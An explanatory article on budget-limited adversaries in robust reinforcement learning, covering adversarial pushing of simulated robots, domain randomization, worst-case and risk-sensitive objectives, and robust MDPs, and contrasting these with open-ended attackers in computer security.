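# Budget-limited adversaries in robust reinforcement learning and open-ended intelligent opponents

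## Two uses of the word "adversary"

In machine learning, an adversary is any process that chooses conditions to make another system do badly. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning build adversaries to train control programs that keep working when conditions change. In computer security, an adversary is a person or program that attacks a system against its owner's wishes. The two fields share vocabulary and some mathematics, so a reader can easily apply a conclusion about one kind of adversary to the other without noticing the difference.

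In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) used a second program to train a better Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The program pushed Hopper's foot during training. It could apply force in two dimensions, up to a set strength, and it earned reward only when Hopper did badly.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) describe a different opponent, an intruder who wants to read, alter or block access to the information in a shared computer. Their examples of blocking include crashing the system and firing a bullet into the machine, and their intruder may well have a legitimate account. They called security a negative requirement because the designer has to show that there is no way in, including ways nobody has thought of yet. The designer does not create this intruder, unlike Pinto and colleagues,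 who wrote their own adversary and could switch it off.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies what counts as success, and a program learns by trial and error how to achieve it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) sets out the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, whose parts are easy to see in Hopper's case.

The *state* describes the situation at one moment. For Hopper it is a list of eleven numbers, including the angles and speeds of the joints. An *action* is what the program does next, which for Hopper means how hard it drives each of the three joints. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. After every step the program receives a *reward*, a single number that is higher when the robot does well, for instance by moving forward without falling. The *policy* is the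 rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Pinto and colleagues used a small neural network as the policy, with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

An *episode* is one run from a starting position to a fall or a time limit. Training consists of running many episodes and adjusting the network after each batch so that actions that led to more total reward become more likely. Many versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so earlier rewards count for more.

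All of this usually happens in a *simulator*, a program that computes the transition rule, because letting a real robot learn by falling over is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But the simulated friction and masses never quite match the real ones. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that these errors act like extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a force against the direction of motion. A program that applies well-chosen extra forces could therefore, they argued, prepare a policy for the simulator's errors.

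### The game between two policies

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment's rules may involve chance, but, according to Ding, they do not respond strategically to the learner. A program that learns where to push does respond strategically, so the mathematics has to account for its responses.

The *protagonist* is the policy being trained. At each step $t$, the protagonist and the adversary both see the state $s_t$. The protagonist picks an action $a_t$ from its action set $A$, and the adversary picks an action $b_t$ from its own set $B$. The simulator computes the next state from $s_t$, $a_t$ and $b_t$. The protagonist receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t, b_t)$ and the adversary receives $-r(s_t, a_t, b_t)$, so the two rewards always sum to zero. This is a *two-player zero-sum Markov game*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

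The protagonist's problem is then

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the protagonist's policy and $\nu$ the adversary's. $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, and the sum is the protagonist's total reward over that episode. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all randomness in the starting state, the simulator, and the policies.

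For a fixed protagonist policy $\mu$, the inner minimum is the total reward $\mu$ earns when the adversary plays its most damaging policy, which game theorists call the best response. The outer maximum selects the protagonist policy whose worst-case reward is highest. This is why the approach is called *minimax*.

A protagonist that solved this problem exactly would be guaranteed at least a certain average reward against every adversary policy that the minimum covers. The minimum covers only policies that choose their actions from $B$. If $B$ contains pushes on the foot up to some maximum strength, "worst case" means only the worst sequence of such pushes. Exact solutions take too much computation for a problem of Hopper's size, so Pinto and colleagues use a learning adversary in place of the minimum, which makes the protagonist look safer than it is if that adversary learns badly.

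The formulation has changed little since 2017. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses the same game. Such a game has at least one Nash equilibrium if it has finitely many states and actions. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. The expected reward at an equilibrium is the same whether the maximum or the minimum is taken first.

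Testing against an adversary can be useful even when nobody expects an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a single failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, but an adversary that searches for failures can. If a powerful adversary deliberately tries to make the system misbehave and cannot, that is strong evidence that the system won't misbehave by chance either. This argument does not justify the reverse inference, that a system which survives a stand-in for accidents will also survive a deliberate opponent.

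### Five questions about an opponent

Security researchers describe an opponent with a *threat model*, which states what the opponent wants, knows and can do, and how the contest proceeds. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without it no experiment could contradict the claim that a system is robust. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines under learned control, applies the same point to attack statistics. A success rate for planting a hidden trigger in a model and a success rate for confusing its camera measure different risks, so comparing them does not show which system is safer.

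*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sets out rules for contests with an adversary. The rules specify what the adversary wants, what it knows, what it can do, who moves last, and how long the contest runs.

The objective of Hopper's adversary is to lower the total reward, no matter how Hopper fails. An intruder usually wants something specific, such as a copy of a file, and may get it while the system keeps working normally. Calling the contest "zero-sum" therefore assumes something about the opponent's goal that is often false for a thief.

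An attacker's knowledge ranges from *white-box* access, which gives it the complete model and its parameters, to *black-box* access, which at most lets it submit inputs and see the outputs. Hopper's adversary sees the current state and learns the rest from experience. For security work, Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. A designer may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, but should not count on hiding the method.

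In the game's notation, $B$ is the set of actions available to the adversary. One way to define this set is with a *budget*, a limit chosen in advance on how much the adversary may change. For Hopper, the budget is the maximum force. Pinto and colleagues point out that a budget of zero is the same as ordinary training, while an unreasonably large one lets the adversary stop the protagonist every time, leaving it nothing to learn. For image classifiers, the budget is usually a distance. The attacker starts from a natural image $x$ and may submit any image $x'$ for which $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $D$ measures how different two images are and $\epsilon$ is a small number. Under one common choice of $D$, no single pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. A budget does not restrict the adversary's other abilities. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable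 Objectives* (2025), a paper about attacks on large language models, lists perturbation budgets alongside the attacker's knowledge and the computation an attack requires.

The order in which players move can matter as much as the moves they can make. Suppose a robot leans left or right, and a pusher shoves it from the left or the right, always with the same strength. The robot scores 1 if it leans into the shove and 0 if it leans away. If the robot feels the shove before it has to lean, it scores 1 every time. If neither sees the other's choice, the robot's best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 1/2 on average whatever the pusher does. If the pusher sees the lean before it shoves, the robot scores 0, even if it chooses at random. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) considers this last version, the hardest for the protagonist,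 in which the adversary observes the protagonist's action before choosing its own.

On a longer timescale, it also matters whether the defence or the attack is designed first. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who moves second has a large advantage. An attack procedure fixed in advance amounts to a distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. In security the defender seldom moves second, because the attacker arrives after the design is finished and can study it.

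The Hopper contest ended after 500 rounds of training. The contest between spammers and developers of mail filters has no set end, and each side revises its methods in response to the other's.

### Limits on resources and limits on strategy

When researchers call an adversary "limited", they may mean that it has limited *resources*, such as force, time, money, computing power or number of attempts. They may also mean that its *strategy* is limited, so that it is allowed to try only certain kinds of things.

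Cryptographers are willing to assume limits on an adversary's resources but not on its strategy. *On the Foundations of Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2019) argues that it makes little sense to assume a particular strategy, because the adversary acts after the design is complete and will look for attacks the designer did not foresee. Only assumptions about its computational abilities are defensible. Cryptographers usually assume that the adversary can run any computation that takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter such as the length of the key. The legitimate user's program must also run in polynomial time, but its polynomial is fixed in advance and preferably small, while the adversary's can be arbitrarily large.

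Hopper's adversary is limited in both resources and strategy. The maximum force limits its resources. The rule that it may only push, and only on the foot, limits its strategy, and this limit is much tighter. Even with ten times the permitted force, the adversary could not push the torso, change the friction of the floor or tamper with the reward count. Pinto and colleagues mention that a designer could grant an adversary "super-powers" of this sort, such as a sudden change in friction, but the designer would have to think of each power and provide it.

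A budget that limits how much an adversary can change may also limit the kinds of moves it can make, and the two limits are easy to confuse. For example, Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a human viewer, but for most images it counts as a large change under the standard distances. A distance budget therefore rules out an easy and inconspicuous move that a real attacker could make. Their better-known example is the stop sign. Many researchers have studied whether an attacker could alter a sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. A vandal with no knowledge of machine learning could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Neither act would fit within the budget, and both are easier than computing a subtle alteration.

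An adversary with few resources can still find a strategy that the defender did not foresee. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes a fraud against a large British bank, which stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it offline. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed in his own PIN, and withdrew the other customer's money. He did not need to break the encryption, because the bank had failed to tie the PIN to the account number.

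An opponent of this sort is an *open-ended adversary*. It may have few resources, but the defender did not list its strategies in advance. The distinction depends on who lists the possible moves and whether anything enforces that list. In a simulator, the code enforces it, because the pushing program can output only the force on the foot. Outside the simulator, the same list is only a guess about what an opponent will do.

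This distinction matters for two questions about budget-limited adversaries. The first is why they seemed safe to run, when deliberately building a program that earns reward only if another system fails sounds risky. The second is why the policies trained against them seemed safe to deploy where a real opponent may use moves the adversary was not allowed. Withholding a move from the adversary makes it easier to contain, but it also means the protagonist never faces that move in training.

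## Domain randomization and worst cases drawn from a fixed range

*Domain randomization* varies the environment's conditions at random during training. It is the simplest way to prepare a policy for conditions that its designer cannot predict. It involves no opponent, and the random choices do not depend on how well the policy is doing. But the designer still has to decide in advance what may change and by how much, just as the designer of Hopper's adversary did. The set of possible environments is called the *uncertainty set*.

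### Drawing a new environment for each episode

An engineer chooses which properties of the simulator to vary, such as the mass of a part, the friction of a surface, the delay before a motor responds or the texture of an object, and sets a range for each. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws a value from each range and builds an environment from those values. The policy runs in that environment without receiving the values as input. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average reward over many draws.

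In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied 95 parameters for a robot arm that moves a puck on a table, including the mass of each link of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. They also varied the time between actions, as a simple model of the delays in a real controller.

The usual reference for the method is a vision study by Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. They did not try to make the simulated training images realistic, and gave every surface a random plain color, a gradient between two colors or a checker pattern. They also varied the lights, moved the camera within a box measuring 10 by 5 by 10 centimeters, and put up to ten irrelevant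 objects on the table. They hypothesized that, with enough variation in training, the real world would appear to the network as one more variation.

Tobin and colleagues tested the network on 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes. It located the objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp them in a cluttered scene. The error was smaller on simulated images, at 0.3 to 0.5 cm. It was larger for some real objects, averaging 3.2 cm for a partly hidden tetrahedron. They kept the table's height fixed, so the network was not prepared for a table of a different height.

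They credit the idea of training on varied simulations to earlier researchers who trained controllers on collections of physical models, and to Sadeghi and Levine, who flew a real quadrotor with a policy trained on varied simulated scenes. The precision and the exclusive use of unrealistic textures were new.

### Ranges that widen as the policy improves

Setting the ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) introduced *automatic domain randomization*, which automates this step. OpenAI used it to train a five-fingered robot hand to solve the puzzle.

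Each property has a lower and an upper limit. At first both limits equal a value calibrated to the real robot, so training begins in a single environment. The algorithm then tests the limits one at a time:

1. It picks a property at random and sets it to its lower or upper limit. It draws all the other properties from their current ranges.
2. It runs the policy in that environment and counts the successes. For the Rubik's cube, a success is a quarter turn of one face or a flip that brings a new face to the top.
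3. Once it has 240 results for the same limit, it averages them. If the average is 20 or more, the limit moves outward by 0.02 units. If it is 10 or less, the limit moves inward by the same amount.

These units are internal to the algorithm. For the size of the cube, one step of 0.02 changes the length of a side by about 0.3%. Many small steps widened the ranges until, by the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 meters per second squared (the real value is about 9.8) and the mass of the cube varied from 36 to 158 grams.

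The clearest evidence that wide ranges helped comes from an easier task, in which the robot hand turns a plain block to a series of target orientations. A perfect run scores 50. Akkaya and colleagues trained one policy on manually set ranges and another on automatically set ranges, for about 14 days each and with otherwise identical settings. In simulation, the manual-range policy scored 42.5 and the automatic-range policy scored 40.5. On the real hand they scored 2.7 and 13.3, a difference that the simulation scores did not predict. A policy trained for longer on wider ranges scored 32.0 on the real hand.

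"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" reports ten trials of a scramble that required 43 successful moves. This is as hard as solving the cube, because it takes the same moves in reverse. The best policy, trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, averaged 26.8 successful moves, got at least halfway in six trials and finished in two. In these trials, the cube had built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to estimate the angles from cameras, it averaged 12.8 successful moves and never finished.

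In the best-known tests of this hand, Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked it with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still completed several turns and flips under each condition, though none of these conditions had appeared in training. These are also the least precise tests of the hand, because the researchers did not count successes, so there is no rate to compare with the undisturbed hand. They also did not search for the poke that would make the hand drop the cube.

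They did measure the effect of a related disturbance in simulation, over 10,000 trials. When they disabled a random joint partway through a trial, the chance of failure jumped, then fell over the following flips as the policy adjusted. The policy never performed quite as well as it did with an intact hand.

Automatic randomization sets the width of each range, but people still choose which properties to vary. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm cannot vary an effect that the simulator does not model. To cover some of these effects, they added a second neural network that interfered with the hand's actions and pushed on the parts of the cube. They gave this network new random weights at the start of each episode and never trained it. They had also tried training such an adversary to make the policy fail, as Pinto and colleagues had done, but the random networks gave better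 transfer to other simulated environments. They argued that although a trained adversary is a stronger opponent, random networks provide more variety, which helps transfer.

Researchers still use randomization. *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (Amiet, Sánchez-Blanco Repgen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a four-legged robot that solves a 4.6 kg cube with its feet. During training, the researchers varied the robot's starting position by up to 10 cm and its heading by up to 5 degrees, varied masses and friction, and applied random pushes. They gradually widened some of the ranges as training progressed. The real robot completed all three solves it attempted, each in about 30 steps over eight or nine minutes.

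Amiet and colleagues also tested the robot outside the training ranges, and the results varied by skill. From starting positions 10 cm beyond the range, the robot flipped the cube in all 15 trials for each direction of flip, but it often failed to turn a layer correctly. On slippery stone, one kind of flip slid the cube along the ground instead of tipping it over. A policy may therefore work somewhat beyond its training range, but testing is needed to find out how far.

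### The mean, the worst fraction and the minimum

There are several ways to score a policy over a fixed uncertainty set $U$. Let $q$ be the probability distribution from which the simulator draws environments, and let $J(\mu, e)$ be the average total reward that policy $\mu$ earns in environment $e$.

Domain randomization uses the mean:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{e \sim q}\left[J(\mu, e)\right]$$

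A good mean can hide a few very bad environments. A stricter score averages only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of environments. This is the *conditional value at risk*, a measure also used in finance:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{e \sim q}\left[J(\mu, e)\ \middle|\ J(\mu, e) \le y_\alpha\right]$$

Here the policy scores $y_\alpha$ or lower in a fraction $\alpha$ of environments. If the set is a finite list of equally likely environments, this averages the lowest scores on the list. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the mean again.

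The strictest score counts only the worst environment:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{e \in U}\ J(\mu, e)$$

This is the minimax approach again, except that the adversary chooses an environment instead of a series of pushes. The probabilities $q$ no longer appear, so a rare environment counts as much as a common one.

Suppose there are ten equally likely environments. Policy A earns 100 in nine of them and 10 in the tenth. Policy B earns 80 in all ten.

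| Score over the ten environments | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 91 | 80 |
| Average of the worst fifth | 55 | 80 |
| Minimum | 10 | 80 |

The worst fifth is two environments, so policy A's score on it is the average of 10 and 100, which is 55. A has the higher mean, but B does better on the other two scores. Which policy is better depends on what a score of 10 means. If it means a slow delivery, A may be the sensible choice, but if it means a crash, B probably is.

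There could also be an eleventh environment that the designer did not think of, in which policy A earns 70 and policy B earns 0. The three scores in the table would stay the same because they use only the environments in the set, so choosing a more pessimistic score does not protect against environments missing from the set. A cautious designer who chose B for its minimum of 80 would have chosen the policy that fails completely in the eleventh environment. If the designer had included that environment, the minima would have been 10 for A and 0 for B, and the strictest score would have favored A.

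### Training on the worst draws

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains a policy to increase its average total reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. The algorithm draws a batch of environments, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest total rewards. With 100 episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the policy learns from the ten worst.

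Training this way from the start was unstable when the fraction was small, because a policy must succeed sometimes before it can learn what works. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all the episodes for the first few rounds.

They tested the method on a simulated Hopper, varying the mass of its torso. A policy trained on a single mass tended to fall over when the mass changed even slightly. They also trained a policy with $\alpha = 0.1$ on masses drawn from a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. It hopped well at every mass they tested, with almost no loss of performance compared with the specialized policies. Robustness can reduce average performance more than it did here, as policy B's lower mean shows.

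### Robust Markov decision processes

Researchers have studied the minimum most thoroughly in *robust Markov decision processes*, an active field since the mid-2000s. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a recent introduction. The transition rule is no longer known exactly. It may be any rule $P$ in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and the policy has to do well under the worst one:

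$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

For general uncertainty sets this problem is NP-hard, as *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) explains, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Researchers usually make it tractable by assuming *rectangularity*. Under this assumption, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each combination of state and action. The worst case then breaks up into many small problems, one for each combination:

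$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s')\right]$$

$V(s)$ is the best guaranteed total reward from state $s$, and $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of allowed next-state probabilities after action $a$ in that state. A computer can start with a guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

Rectangularity makes the problem easier to solve, but it also makes the adversary stronger. A small example from Grand-Clément's notes has a starting state, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. The first action leads to the good state with probability $p$, and the second with probability $1-p$. If $p$ is unknown but the same for both actions, a policy that chooses between them with a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. Under rectangularity, the adversary may use $p = 0$ for the first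 action and $p = 1$ for the second. Both actions then lead to the bad state, so the same policy never reaches the good one.

In effect, this adversary responds after seeing the action, like the pusher who shoves after the robot has leaned. It can also be physically unrealistic, such as by making the floor slippery at one time step and rough at the next, whereas domain randomization usually keeps the floor the same for a whole episode.

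### An adversary with an information budget

An intermediate approach lets the adversary make bad environments more likely, but only up to a limit. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, measure the change with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a quantity from information theory. If the simulator normally draws environment $k$ with probability $q_k$ and the adversary changes this to $w_k$, the divergence is

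$$D(w \,\|\, q) = \sum_k w_k \ln \frac{w_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the adversary changes nothing, and it grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones. The adversary may choose any probabilities for which the divergence stays within a budget $\kappa$. Its best choice has a simple form:

$$w_k \propto q_k\, e^{-\beta h_k}$$

Here $h_k$ estimates how well the policy does in environment $k$. A larger $\beta$ shifts more weight to the environments where the policy does badly, and $\beta$ is as large as the budget allows.

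In the example with ten environments, policy A keeps its mean score of 91 when the budget is zero. A budget of about 0.51 lets the adversary raise the probability of A's bad environment from 10% to 50%, which lowers A's score to 55. A budget of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, lets it make the bad environment certain, which lowers the score to 10. A's score thus falls smoothly from its mean to its minimum as the budget grows, while policy B scores 80 at every budget. But no finite budget lets the adversary select the eleventh environment, because its original probability is zero and giving it any weight makes the divergence infinite.

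Kim and Sreenath's full method has a second adversary, with its own budget, that shifts probability toward bad outcomes at each step of an episode. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a cable. In training, the load weighed at most 0.25 kg and the cable was at most 0.5 m long. In the test, they doubled both, as well as the range of random forces.

| Training method | Tracking error in the harder test (cm) | Crashes |
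|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 18.2 | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 14.6 | 12% |
| Worst-fraction training (EPOpt) | 13.9 | 16% |
| Learned force adversary | 15.2 | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 9.4 | 0% |

All four robust methods did better than ordinary training, and the new method did best. Kim and Sreenath based the crash rates on 20 episodes, so the difference between 0% and 12% could be chance, but the difference between 0% and 40% is much less likely to be. The tracking errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, which makes the methods that crashed more look better than they were. The test also included only familiar kinds of change. The load was heavier and the cable longer than in training, but nothing cut the cable or gave the quadrotor a false position.

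### When randomization transfers to the real world

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) explains mathematically why a policy with a good average over simulated environments should do well in one particular real environment. It assumes that the real world is one of the environments in the set, although nobody knows which, and that training finds the policy with the best possible mean. It defines the *sim-to-real gap* as how much less reward this policy earns in the real environment than the best policy designed for that environment.

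Suppose the set contains $n$ equally likely environments and some policy has a gap of at most $C$ in every one. Its gaps then add up to at most $nC$. The policy with the best mean has the smallest total gap, so its total is also at most $nC$. No gap can be negative, so this policy's gap in any single environment, including the real one, is at most $nC$.

The ten environments show how loose this bound can be. Suppose the best possible score in each is 100. Policy B has a gap of 20 in every environment, so the bound is 200. Policy A has the better mean, but its gap in the worst environment is 90. That is within the bound, so the bound does not prevent A from doing very badly if that environment turns out to be the real one.

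Chen and colleagues get a more useful result by considering policies with memory. Such a policy can use the early part of an episode to work out which environment it is in, and then behave accordingly. For an episode of $H$ steps, they prove that the gap is at most of order

$$D\sqrt{n^3 H \log(nH)}$$

Here $D$ limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. With ten environments, making an episode 100 times as long raises the bound on the gap only about 13-fold, so the loss per step shrinks. They also prove that no policy can avoid a gap of order $\sqrt{H}$ in the worst case.

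The robot hand seems to have worked much this way. Akkaya and colleagues gave its policy a memory and trained a separate program to predict from that memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of an episode, the program did little better than chance. After the hand had handled the cube for a while, the program was right more than 80% of the time. When the researchers erased the memory partway through a trial, the next flip of the cube took longer.

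The theorem depends on several conditions that a deliberate opponent need not meet. The real environment has to be in the set. If the set is infinite, as when friction can take any value in a range, training must also have a reasonable chance of drawing an environment close to the real one, and the policy has to perform similarly in similar environments. Chen and colleagues construct cases where this last condition fails and the gap grows in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate.

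The limit on $D$ means the policy must always be able to return to any earlier state. This rules out mistakes that cannot be undone, such as a robot breaking its arm while learning about its surroundings. The environment must also keep the same rules for the whole episode. An opponent can violate this condition by behaving harmlessly while the policy is learning about it and changing its behavior afterwards.

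### Random removals and targeted removals

An opponent that chooses its moves deliberately can do much more damage than random selection from the same moves. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, May 2026) studied this with programs that learn simplified poker by playing against themselves. At some decision points, an adversary removes one of the protagonist's legal actions, such as folding, before the protagonist chooses. The paper compared random removals with removals chosen by an adversary that had learned where they do the most damage.

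In the largest game, where the protagonist could face 5,531 situations, its average reward per hand was −0.09 with no removals, −0.63 with random removals and −3.00 with targeted ones. Because part of this difference could come from the number of situations affected, Kujur ran a separate comparison in a smaller game, with the same number affected in both conditions. The protagonist scored −1.03 with random removals and −2.32 with targeted ones, so the choice of situations mattered a great deal.

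The damage from removing an action depends on how often the protagonist reaches that situation and how much worse its remaining options are. Random removal mostly affects situations where one of these is small. In a second experiment, a chase on a five-by-five grid, always removing the "up" move did the protagonist no harm because it found another route. Removing whichever move mattered most at each position lowered its reward from 0.70 to −0.58.

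Kujur then tried two defenses based on random removals. Against the targeted adversary, a protagonist with standard training scored −2.45. Training with actions dropped at random raised the score to −1.82, but the margins of error overlapped. Training on a collection of random removal patterns gave −2.64. Training on random removals therefore gave little or no protection, even though each individual removal the adversary made was of a kind that could have occurred in training.

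Another possible reason for this result is that much of the damage comes from the loss of the actions themselves, which no training could restore. A player who cannot fold, for example, is worse off however well it has prepared. When Kujur trained a new protagonist from scratch against one fixed pattern of targeted removals, the protagonist still scored −2.71. The games were also small, with at most five actions to choose from, and in the main experiments the adversary could see the protagonist's private cards. An adversary that saw only public information did less damage, but still more than random removal.

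Kujur's study and that of Akkaya and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Akkaya and colleagues found random networks more useful in training than a trained adversary, but they tested their policies in other randomized simulations, with no adversary searching for weaknesses. Kujur tested against an adversary that chose its moves to do the most harm.

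## Training against an adversary with a limited force

Random disturbances seldom hit a policy where it is weakest, and a designer who randomizes the simulator still has to choose in advance every property to vary. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues used *robust adversarial reinforcement learning* on Hopper, training a second policy to learn when and how to push it.

### Model errors as extra forces

The method descends from *H-infinity control*, a branch of control theory that designs controllers for the worst disturbance instead of the average one. It treats nature as the opponent in a zero-sum game. Its central quantity, the H-infinity norm, measures how much a system can amplify a disturbance. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, write its square as

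$$\|T\|_\infty^2 = \sup_{w \neq 0}\ \frac{\sum_t \|y_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|w_t\|^2}$$

Here $w_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, and $y_t$ is the output that the controller should keep small. The symbol $\sup$ means the highest value that any disturbance can reach or approach.

A cart on a track makes a simple example. Let $x$ be its distance from a target, $u$ the controller's push and $w$ the disturbance, so that the next distance is

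$$x' = x + u + w$$

Suppose the cart starts on target. If the controller always sets $u = -x$, each new distance equals the previous disturbance, and the ratio is 1. If it sets $u = -x/2$, a steady disturbance of 1 drives the distance toward 2 and the ratio toward 4, so the first controller is better by this measure. Neither ratio depends on the size of the disturbance, so this kind of guarantee holds without a cap on $w$, provided the motor can supply whatever force $u$ the controller sets.

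Lee and Lee note that such games give strong guarantees but are too hard to solve for systems with more than a few dimensions. Morimoto and Doya brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 2005 with a method that learns a controller, a disturber and a value function without a model of how the system moves. Pinto and colleagues extended this method to neural networks and more complicated simulated bodies.

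The cart also shows how an error in the simulator can act like an extra force. Suppose the real cart has a weak motor that delivers only 70% of the commanded force. Then

$$x' = x + 0.7u = x + u + (-0.3u)$$

The real cart moves exactly as the simulated cart would if something pushed it with $w = -0.3u$. If $u$ never exceeds 1 in size, this push never exceeds 0.3. A policy that can handle any push up to 0.6 can therefore handle the weak motor, even without training on weak motors. This makes the method attractive because Pinto and colleagues considered it infeasible to list every way a simulator might be wrong.

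The same cart shows the limits of this argument. If a technician connects the motor backwards, the cart follows $x' = x - u$, which is equivalent to adding a push of $-2u$. This push can be as large as 2, so a policy prepared for pushes up to 0.6 is not protected against it. The argument also requires the error to act where the adversary can push. This is always true for the cart, which has only one place to push, but a robot with several joints has many, so an error may act where the adversary cannot.

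### The alternating procedure

Pinto and colleagues train the two policies in turns:

1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and run a batch of episodes in which both policies act. For each step, record the state, the protagonist's action and the reward $r$. Update the protagonist to increase its total reward. Repeat this a set number of times.
3. Hold the protagonist fixed and run new episodes. For each step, record the state, the adversary's action and $-r$. Update the adversary to increase its own total, which lowers the protagonist's. Repeat this a set number of times.
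4. Go back to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is complete.

For a policy that is learning, a fixed opponent is part of the environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can update each policy while the other stays fixed. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, which limits how far a single update can change a policy.

They advise against using one fixed adversary, because the protagonist could learn to counter only that adversary's habits. An adversary that keeps learning finds new weaknesses as the protagonist fixes old ones. It serves the same purpose as keeping only the worst episodes in EPOpt, and its maximum force corresponds to the fraction $\alpha$.

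Pinto and colleagues used five standard tasks: a cart that balances a pole (InvertedPendulum), a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a three-link chain that swims through thick fluid (Swimmer), a one-legged hopper (Hopper), and a two-legged walker (Walker2d). They had the adversary push each body in places where a push would be hard to handle, rather than give the adversary the same controls as the protagonist.

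| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Best policy, ordinary training | Best policy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Center of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | Center of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

The adversary's learned pushes made physical sense. When the cart stood still and the pole was tilting, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go faster and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have done less damage, because the cart could have slowed down. The adversary pushed against Hopper's forward motion when Hopper was in the air, and pushed upward when it was on the ground, which reduced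 the foot's grip.

### Results in simulation

The rewards in the table come from tests without an adversary. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task from different random starting points, and the table gives the best policy's reward. Adversarial training raised the best reward by about 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d, and made no useful difference on the other three tasks.

The best of 50 runs overstates the performance most engineers can expect, since they don't have the resources for 50 runs. Averaged over all 50, adversarial training earned higher rewards on all four of the harder tasks, including Hopper and Swimmer. On Hopper, its rewards also varied much less from run to run, so a poor policy was less likely, though the best policy was no better.

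After training, Pinto and colleagues varied the simulated mass of the pole or torso on every task except Swimmer, where mass made little difference. They also varied friction for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. When friction changed, policies from ordinary training lost much of their reward, while policies from adversarial training lost less. When mass and friction changed together, the adversarially trained policies for Hopper and HalfCheetah did better at most combinations.

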